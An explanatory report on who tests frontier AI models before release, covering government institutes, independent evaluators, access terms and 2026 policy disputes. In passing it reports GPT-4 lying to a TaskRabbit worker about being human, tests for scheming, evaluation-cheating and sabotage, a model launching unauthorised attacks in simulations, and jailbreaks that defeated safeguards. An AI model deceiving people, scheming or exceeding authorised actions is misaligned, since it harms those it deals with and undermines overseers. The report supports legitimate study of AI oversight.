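# Who tests frontier AI models before release, whether they are named, and who should check them

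## What is pre-deployment testing, and who carries it out?

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model before its public release. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Testers check them mainly for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon, and for misbehaviour, such as deceiving the people who oversee them. The developer, the company that trains and releases the model, runs its own tests. It may also invite outsiders, called evaluators or testers, who work for governments, non-profit organisations or private firms.

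In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out plans for a state testing body. According to the paper, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. The case for outside testing began with this problem.

### One release, from checkpoint to system card

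In this example, a developer called Larkfield plans to release a model called L-5 on 14 April 2026. The developer, model and dates are invented, but real developers and testers have described the steps.

Engineers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. On 2 March, Larkfield's staff choose a late checkpoint, which they expect to resemble the finished product, and start their internal tests. They work in two stages, which is typical according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers. Staff first test whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone build a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests, and staff then test whether the safeguards work and whether the remaining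 risk is acceptable. L-5's results are well below Larkfield's threshold for biology and close to its threshold for hacking.

For outside testing, Larkfield gives a government institute and an independent evaluator (a non-governmental one that the developer does not own) access to the 2 March checkpoint from 9 March until 3 April. This access window can be longer than the time an evaluator spends testing. Both testers get the model in two forms, one with its safeguards and one "helpful-only" form that answers any request, however harmful. When the safeguarded form refuses a request, the tester learns little about what the model could do for someone who found a way past the refusal. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company's testers in cybersecurity and biosafety worked with models both with and without such protections.

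The institute follows the plan in UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account by the UK AI Security Institute of its early work. It writes and approves its experiments, and even a draft of its report, before it touches the model, because time will be short. Then it tests in tiers:

- A light tier of automated tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
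- If those tests show a relevant jump in capability, a standard tier adds one to two weeks of work by hand.
- An elevated tier, for large jumps or worrying findings, takes several weeks. It includes full red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model or break its safeguards.

UK AISI called these tiers its ideal end state, so they are goals, not a record of how long its tests took.

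At Larkfield, the light tier ends on 20 March, when L-5 unexpectedly solves hacking exercises that the company's previous model failed. The institute moves to the standard tier. Testers spend much of the next two weeks on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. They reword their instructions, connect the model to software tools, or train it further on the kind of task being tested. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Testers can also make a model look stronger than it is by tuning their methods on the same tasks they later score, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

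Meanwhile, on 27 March, Larkfield's engineers finish a newer checkpoint that handles long tasks better, and customers will get this version. The institute has time to repeat only its automated tests on it. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models that are similar enough to the final one, but it acknowledges that nobody has settled how to define "similar".

The evaluators report on 3 April, eleven days before the planned release. The institute would like several more weeks for the elevated tier. Larkfield's managers, who alone decide what to do, meet on 8 April. They add a filter for hacking requests and keep the release date. On 14 April the company releases L-5 with a system card, its public report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Half a page of the card summarises the outside tests. Larkfield may or may not have mentioned there that most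 of the institute's work concerned the older checkpoint, which readers would want to know.

### What each kind of tester can and cannot do

The developer's own staff know the model best. They can test every checkpoint, read internal records and change the model when they find a problem. They can also run experiments that are hard to run elsewhere. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI's staff trained a version towards dangerous skills to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. OpenAI judged that few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure to repeat this, so it asked outsiders to review the method over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response and published its reasons for the recommendations it rejected. However, staff have a stake in the release, and OpenAI gives protection against "self-confirmation" as a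 reason to involve outsiders.

A government institute is a state body that tests frontier models. DSIT argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, since these require very sensitive information. It also described government testing as independent of commercial pressure. UK AISI acknowledged in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it could not evaluate every released model and chose among them by estimated risk, using clues such as the amount of computing power used in training. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential and publishes only part of its results. The legal powers of such institutes differ by country and have been changing.

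Independent evaluators bring methods that the developer did not design. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, tests how well models carry out long tasks without human help. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. These groups cannot compel a company to show them anything. Anyone can test a public model, but testing before release needs the developer's consent, on whatever terms the contract sets. METR's *Evaluation reports* page lists 13 reports between March 2023 and November 2025, ten of which METR marked as partnerships with developers. The other three, done without company involvement, all concern Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, that anyone can download.

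Only some of the outsiders involved in testing act as a check on the developer. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outsiders who confirm the developer's findings, or challenge them with different methods, from specialists who add to the developer's own capacity. A biologist hired to help write a company's internal tests is one of the specialists, so a system card that counts her among "external experts" gives readers little information about independent scrutiny.

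### Evaluation, audit and licence

UK AISI uses "evaluation" to mean assessing what an AI system can do, using a range of techniques. These are question banks, red-teaming, tests of the model as an "agent" that uses tools and makes longer plans, and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. Each result applies to one version of one model under the conditions of the test.

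In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company does what it says. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such audits for the leading developers. In its definition, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety and security claims, and assesses its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit covers matters that no test of a model could reveal, such as how the company protects its information and how it uses models internally before releasing them. At Larkfield, an auditor would check whether the managers had the institute's findings in front of them on 8 April, and whether they applied the company's published threshold for hacking.

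Some work falls between testing a model and auditing a company. In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Reviewing a company's argument is closer to auditing than to measuring a model, but it is much narrower than an audit of the whole company.

A licence, by contrast, permits a company to release a model, and only an authority with the legal power to refuse can issue one. Nobody in the Larkfield example has that power, and the British institute disclaimed it from the start. DSIT wrote in 2023 that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would bear no responsibility for release decisions. UK AISI later added a scientific reason, judging the field too young for evaluations to serve as certification. A company that announces that a government institute tested its model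 is therefore reporting an evaluation, not official approval.

### How outside testing began, 2022 to 2024

Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI, left in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop these tests. TIME reported in March 2024 that she started a team known as ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a safety organisation. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview about the work, Barnes said the aim was to have someone check whether potentially dangerous systems are safe before they are released.

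OpenAI gave the team early access to several versions of GPT-4, and in March 2023 Barnes published an account of the tests, which also covered Anthropic's Claude. The team tested whether a model could survive and spread without human help. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* explains, the testers connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. They then investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a small amount of money, could earn more and set up further copies, and found that it could not do so effectively. In one exercise, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

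The limits of the test matter more than this exchange for judging the test's result. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and did not have the version that OpenAI released, which handled longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune the model and test the released version before anyone could judge that version's abilities reliably. So the first well-known outside test of a frontier model had the same checkpoint problem as the Larkfield example.

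Governments followed within months. The British prime minister announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, and a week later Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told Parliament that it would succeed an existing government taskforce. The launch coincided with a summit at Bletchley Park, where, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders from ten countries and the European Union met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They recognised the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, both before and after deployment. Their statement expressed shared plans and ambitions but set no penalty for a company that withheld its models from testing. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* lists Britain, the United States and Singapore among the countries that founded national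 testing bodies in this period.

UK AISI announced in its third progress report that pre-deployment testing had begun. People in the field doubted that the tests were good enough. "The evals are not ready," Chris Painter told TIME. He was policy director of METR, as ARC Evals was called after it became a separate organisation.

On 29 August 2024 the American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reached its first agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic would each give it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

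The first results came that autumn, from tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American and British institutes both tested the model before its release on 22 October, and the results appeared four weeks later, on 19 November. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the joint exercise, though MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that each institute ran separate, complementary tests. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* named both institutes and METR. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that by the end of the year the two governments had also tested o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December.

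### Four things to check in a tester

Given this history, a reader who learns that an outsider tested a model has reason to ask whether that outsider is competent, independent, secure and candid about the results.

Competence is a tester's ability to find any dangerous capabilities a model has. It requires knowledge of the risk, skill at elicitation, and tests that measure what they are meant to measure. The Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that experts who combine elicitation skill with deep knowledge of a field such as biology were still scarce. Competence matters most when a tester finds nothing, because the model may lack the capability or the test may have failed to reveal it.

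A tester is independent if nobody with a stake in the result has power over it. The most obvious source of such power is money. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, whereas OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. Control over access is a less obvious source, since a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the tester back. Governments also have a stake in the results. DSIT expected the British institute's work to help advanced AI become more widely adopted in the UK.

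Testers create a security risk if they could leak or release what they work with. They handle unreleased models, some without safeguards, along with trade secrets and techniques for extracting harmful capabilities. UK AISI warned that evaluators' work could also produce systems more dangerous than the ones they received. It limits access to staff on named lists and uses code names for each major company and each pre-release exercise.

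Candour about results means reporting unwelcome findings and gaps in the work. A tester may not be fully free to do this, because its contract may give the developer a say in what it publishes. OpenAI, for example, reviews and approves publications by its outside assessors for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Testers may also choose to withhold information, as UK AISI does with details of its methods, because a developer that knew them might manipulate the outcome. But a tester can keep its questions secret and still, if its contract allows, tell the public which checkpoint it tested, for how long, and what it had to leave out.

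## What do government institutes test, and who decides which of them gets access?

The main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office. They test for much the same dangers but have different powers to get access to models. AISI and CAISI work under voluntary agreements and cannot compel developers to let them test a model. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can demand access under EU law, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse.

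In 2026 the US government also began to affect who could use new American models. In June it forced one developer to suspend two models for more than two weeks. In September, according to press reports, it asked two developers to keep new models from British testers.

The position in December 2026 was as follows:

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a government department, with no AI statute behind it | Part of a Commerce Department agency, acting on the commerce secretary's directives | The EU AI Act of 2024 |
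| Main risks | Hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, weak safeguards | Hacking, biology, chemical weapons, risks from foreign models | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Access | Voluntary, often before release and without safeguards | Voluntary, often before release and with reduced safeguards; some testing is classified | Can demand access, with fines for refusal |
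| Power to stop a release | None | None of its own | No approval before release, but the Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |

### AISI tests what developers agree to share

AISI is a directorate of DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, according to AISI's website. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that Britain has no general AI law like the EU's and that AISI's findings are not binding. AISI still neither approves nor bans models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. It gets models before release through voluntary agreements with the major developers, The Indian Express reported in October 2026. AISI has added to these arrangements with a Google DeepMind research memorandum, announced in December 2025, and a Microsoft partnership on testing dangerous capabilities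 and safeguards, announced on 5 May 2026.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers hacking, chemistry and biology, and autonomy. In the autonomy tests, AISI looks for signs that a model could speed up AI research or copy itself onto other computers, and for the simpler skills that either would require. It also tests whether models cheat in evaluations or would sabotage safety research.

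Other tests check a model's safeguards by trying to "jailbreak" it, which means finding instructions that get it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Raconteur reported AISI's results for 22 models, all of which were vulnerable. AISI identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours across 1.8 million attempts. It did not name the models, so customers could not use the results to choose between suppliers.

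#### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an example of what a government test can tell the public. Anthropic had not released the model generally. Only American organisations and AISI had been given access, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

AISI measured hacking ability in two ways. The first was capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

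Each exercise tests a single skill, but a real attacker has to combine many. AISI therefore also used a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The range, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that the whole attack would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

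These figures depend on how many tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) the testers let the model use. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AISI allowed 100 million tokens and that performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker who could pay for more tokens might therefore have got further.

The figures also describe only one version of the model. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system. The newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts, while the earlier one had never succeeded, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Both versions had the same name, so someone who had read only the April results would have underestimated the newer one.

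#### What happened with GPT-5.5

The Mythos Preview test measured what a model could do but did not settle whether anyone should release such a model. That question became important soon afterwards, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests. AISI found GPT-5.5 to be about as capable at hacking as Mythos Preview.

AISI had tested those safeguards too. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's refusals across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for hacking. AISI could not properly check that version. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for the model's safety.

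Hashim acknowledged that the repaired safeguards might well have worked, and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts. He objected that a private company made the final decision and had no duty to listen to the testers. The case supports him on that point, since AISI had found a serious weakness before release and OpenAI alone decided whether the repair was good enough.

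Raconteur reported that OpenAI and Anthropic objected to the lack of common methods between AISI and CAISI. If two institutes test the same model differently, a developer may get different results and have no clear way to choose between them. An international network of institutes has started to work on this. Its members include bodies from Britain, the United States and the EU, and it had completed its first guidance on good practice by the time it met in Seoul in July, according to AISI (2026). The guidance may bring methods closer together, but no institute has to follow it.

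### CAISI and its agreements of May 2026

CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025 and made it the industry's main point of contact in government (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

On 5 May 2026 the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said the institute's 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, officials had renegotiated these partnerships to match Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not say in the announcement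 which terms had changed.

The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. NIST described how this works in practice:

- Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards.
- Staff from other parts of government may take part. They also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies who work on AI and national security.
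- The agreements allow testing in classified environments, where testers could use secret information about weapons or hacking methods.

By that date, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The figure shows that the institute was busy and developers were sharing models early. It is weak evidence of anything more, because NIST did not say in the announcement how many of the tests were done before release, how long they lasted or whether any developer changed its plans as a result.

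#### A tester that also promotes the industry

CAISI's mandate is narrower than AISI's in some respects and wider in others. Its national security tests concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also examines foreign models for security flaws, hidden "backdoors" and foreign influence, and compares American progress with that of other countries. For example, it assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 for anyone to download. Testing a downloadable model needs no agreement with its developer.

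Under the same mandate, CAISI must represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and work for US "dominance" of international standards. It is therefore supposed to find dangers in American models and also help American companies succeed abroad. These tasks can be compatible, because a dangerous failure would harm the industry too. But a finding that embarrassed a leading American company could strengthen the case for the foreign regulation that CAISI must oppose.

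The choice of director also showed how closely the department controls the institute. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, was reportedly in line for the post. Axios wrote that the department had reportedly pushed him out after four days, while Transformer cited a report that it had changed its mind as he was starting the job. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, became director instead.

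#### Is CAISSI the same institute?

In the autumn of 2026, a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) appeared in official documents. It is almost certainly CAISI renamed, because NIST's page for CAISSI carries CAISI's research blog and news and describes the same role as industry's main contact in government.

The likely cause is an executive order that President Trump signed in late September. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) gives its title as "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in public communications, including websites and reports, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. For now, the new term has the same legal definition as the old one.

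NIST does not say when the institute changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes guidance on AI incidents that CAISSI and two security agencies published on 16 October. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* also identifies CAISSI as NIST's centre. If the September order prompted the change, it happened between late September and 16 October 2026. NIST's news items still use the name CAISI.

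### The executive order of June 2026

CAISI's agreements did not specify which models the government most wanted to see or how early. Trump addressed both questions in an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

The order directs officials to develop a classified test of hacking ability and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, then decides which models exceed it and count as "covered frontier models". The order also directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" who will also receive it early. The partners are meant to use the model to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as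 power and water systems.

CAISI has only a small role in this process. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work, and they consult the commerce secretary through NIST's director. The classified test covers only hacking, so the order leaves biology and chemistry to CAISI's own agreements.

#### Did a 90-day mandatory review become a 30-day voluntary one?

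Trump had been expected to sign an earlier draft in May. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, that draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, which the final order reduced to a voluntary 30-day review. The signed text confirms this description of the final order. Its framework is voluntary, and section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a compulsory licence, "preclearance" or permit for new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, likewise found no government veto over launches.

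The signed text cannot show what the draft contained, and press accounts differ. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* also reports a cut from 90 days to 30, but does not call the earlier review mandatory. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the draft "nearly identical" to the final order, which would be an odd description if the draft had required testing. The evidence for the shorter period is therefore stronger than the evidence that officials dropped a mandatory review.

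The government may have access for *up to* 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which can be well before the public gets it. Many summaries simplify this rule. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could have access from 2 August, 60 days before the public release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* also says that the practical delay for the open market can be longer than 30 days. Since 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer a week and still be within the framework.

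#### The framework that nobody outside could read

Officials had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The administration then declined to publish it. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that prominent organisations on the left and the right had written to ask for its release, warning that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust.

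Officials have reason to keep the hacking test secret, as AISI does with details of its methods, but the case for withholding the rest of the framework seems weaker. While it remains unpublished, outsiders cannot tell what participating developers have agreed to, how officials choose trusted partners, or what happens if the government finds a problem on day 29.

### Did the voluntary review become a licence?

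The June order did not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, and it gave no authority the power to block a release. Yet ten days later the government stopped Anthropic from offering two models.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would be subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which control the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries and to foreign nationals (Dasgupta, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*, 2026). The department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to the models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

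The government relaxed the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Anthropic said it could offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Engadget cited reports that about 100 organisations regained access. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. This followed a review of national security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

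The reasons for the original order are less certain. Engadget cited earlier reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department that the models were vulnerable to jailbreaks. Anthropic defended its safeguards. Engadget also cited a *Financial Times* report that Lutnick lifted the ban on Fable after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) also reports.

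For Anthropic, this worked much like a licence. The company could not offer its models, a government department reviewed them, the company reportedly accepted a condition, and an official announced his approval. But unlike with an ordinary licence, Anthropic had already launched the models. The process also wasn't part of the voluntary review, since the framework for that review was not due until August.

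The department could do this because the promise in the June order is limited. Section 3(c) prevents anyone from reading *that section* as authority for compulsory licensing. It does not remove the government's powers under other laws, such as export control, and section 5 expressly preserves each department's existing legal authority. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for review would know that the government could restrict the model anyway.

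The same month, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered the model only to a small group of vetted partners, CNA reported. There were no reports that the government used legal force. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI may have complied because it agreed with the safety concerns or because it wanted to avoid what had just happened to Anthropic.

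The events of June therefore show that the US government could stop a release or get a delay by asking, but not that every new model needed its permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an account of its release process in November, describes a safety review at each stage, which the company's Safety Advisory Group may examine and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee. OpenAI also presented holding back GPT-6.1 Astra as its own decision, made because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

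Federal policy was still unsettled in December. In late September, several leading developers signed a White House accord that commits them to internal monitoring, independent outside assessments and board committees that receive the results. Indian Defense News describes the accord as voluntary and only "morally binding". In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI. That would take its work into early February 2027.

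### How AISI lost access to new models, and what it got back

The American measures affected Britain. The June order against Anthropic covered all foreign nationals, so on its face it would have covered AISI's staff. In April, the institute had been one of the few organisations outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview, but by September it was in the same position as everyone else abroad.

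On 9 September, Semafor reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. People in Britain feared that Washington would become the only place where frontier models were reviewed. According to The Indian Express, AISI said in a letter published that month that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, which would mean that Anthropic had not singled out the British institute. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had paused its highest-risk hacking tests after a testing incident and could resume most evaluation work only around 1 October. The pause overlapped with the dispute, but that alone is not evidence that it caused Anthropic's decision.

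On **25 September**, the dispute widened to include OpenAI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to give AISI access. The reported reason was that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them.

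This explanation is the least certain part of the story. The Indian Express attributes the request to "reports" without naming a source, and British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. If the reports were right, the decision about British access had partly moved from the developers to the White House; otherwise, two companies had used their freedom under a voluntary agreement. AISI could not have forced them to share the models in either case.

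Some of AISI's work with OpenAI's models continued despite the dispute. On 28 September the institute published a test of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The reported refusal concerned newer models.

**12 October.** Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", which is Google's model. The September reports had not mentioned Google. Narayan did not list all the models, so his statement did not establish that Anthropic had shared Mythos 5.1. He said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

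On 1 December, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested without their safeguards. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI had not planted a route for the attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

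AISI called these results a minimum estimate of what the models could do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives reasons to think the results may instead overstate it. The network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off some Windows protections, and a setup mistake let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test shows a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions, but it cannot show how the models would do against a well-defended company.

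The comparison also shows why access to new models matters to a government. AISI had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer. If it had been able to test only GPT-5.6 Sol, the results would have supported that expectation. Instead, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre used the findings to tell British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

By December, AISI had access to recent models from Google and OpenAI. It planned to run the Zero Energy test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Neither the minister's statement nor the December results showed whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

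### What the EU can demand

The EU approached the same problem through legislation. The AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, and adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause serious harm across the Union. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The EU Code of Practice, which developers can follow to meet these duties, names four risks that they must always consider:

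- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- hacking
- loss of human control over the model
- harmful manipulation of people.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until a year later. It acts through the AI Office. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require documents from a developer. If those are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to help, and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

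Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the Act, a developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. The office's power to evaluate models is meant for checking compliance or investigating a particular risk, whereas AISI tries to test important models routinely before release. A cooperative developer might therefore give AISI access to a model weeks before the AI Office had any reason to ask for it.

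After Anthropic declined to share its latest model in September, the British government could only negotiate. The European Commission, by contrast, could fine a developer that sold the same model in the EU and refused a lawful request for access. But this power depends on the developer doing business there. AISI's letter indicated that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. If so, Anthropic had probably not placed it on the EU market, and the AI Office would have had little basis for demanding to test it.

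## Who are the independent evaluators, and on what terms do they work?

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for outside checks on AI companies, estimates that there are a few dozen independent evaluators worldwide (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Most are small. CNBC (2026) reported in October that METR, one of the most prominent, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. The leading developers employ thousands.

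The table describes eight evaluators as they stood in late 2026.

| Evaluator | What it tests | Legal form | Where its money comes from | Do developers pay it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | How well models work without human help; developers' own risk assessments | Non-profit | Donations, mainly from foundations | No, but they give it free access |
| Apollo Research | Scheming | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
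| Transluce | Model behaviour, for example on mental health | Non-profit | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Redwood Research | Risks of humans losing control of AI | Non-profit | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| SecureBio | Biology skills and the safeguards around them | Non-profit | Partly developers; other sources not confirmed | Some cover its costs |
| Irregular | Hacking | Company | Private investors | Not confirmed |
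| Faculty | Safeguards, and whether models act in line with human values | Part of Accenture, a consulting firm | Clients | Yes, Anthropic does |
| Vals AI | Performance on tasks from particular industries | Company | Private investors | Not confirmed |

A high score on a Vals AI benchmark is good news for customers, whereas a high score on one of SecureBio's tests may mean the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

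The field is also growing quickly. Vals AI went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. The same month, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Donors may pay commitments over several years, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but METR clearly has far more money than before and did not get it from developers.

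### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with an unusually frank account of the terms. According to METR, OpenAI provided:

- the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards
- the model's raw chain of thought, which is the text it produces while working through a problem
- a guide to setting up the model with Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents
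- updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier Frontier Risk Report.

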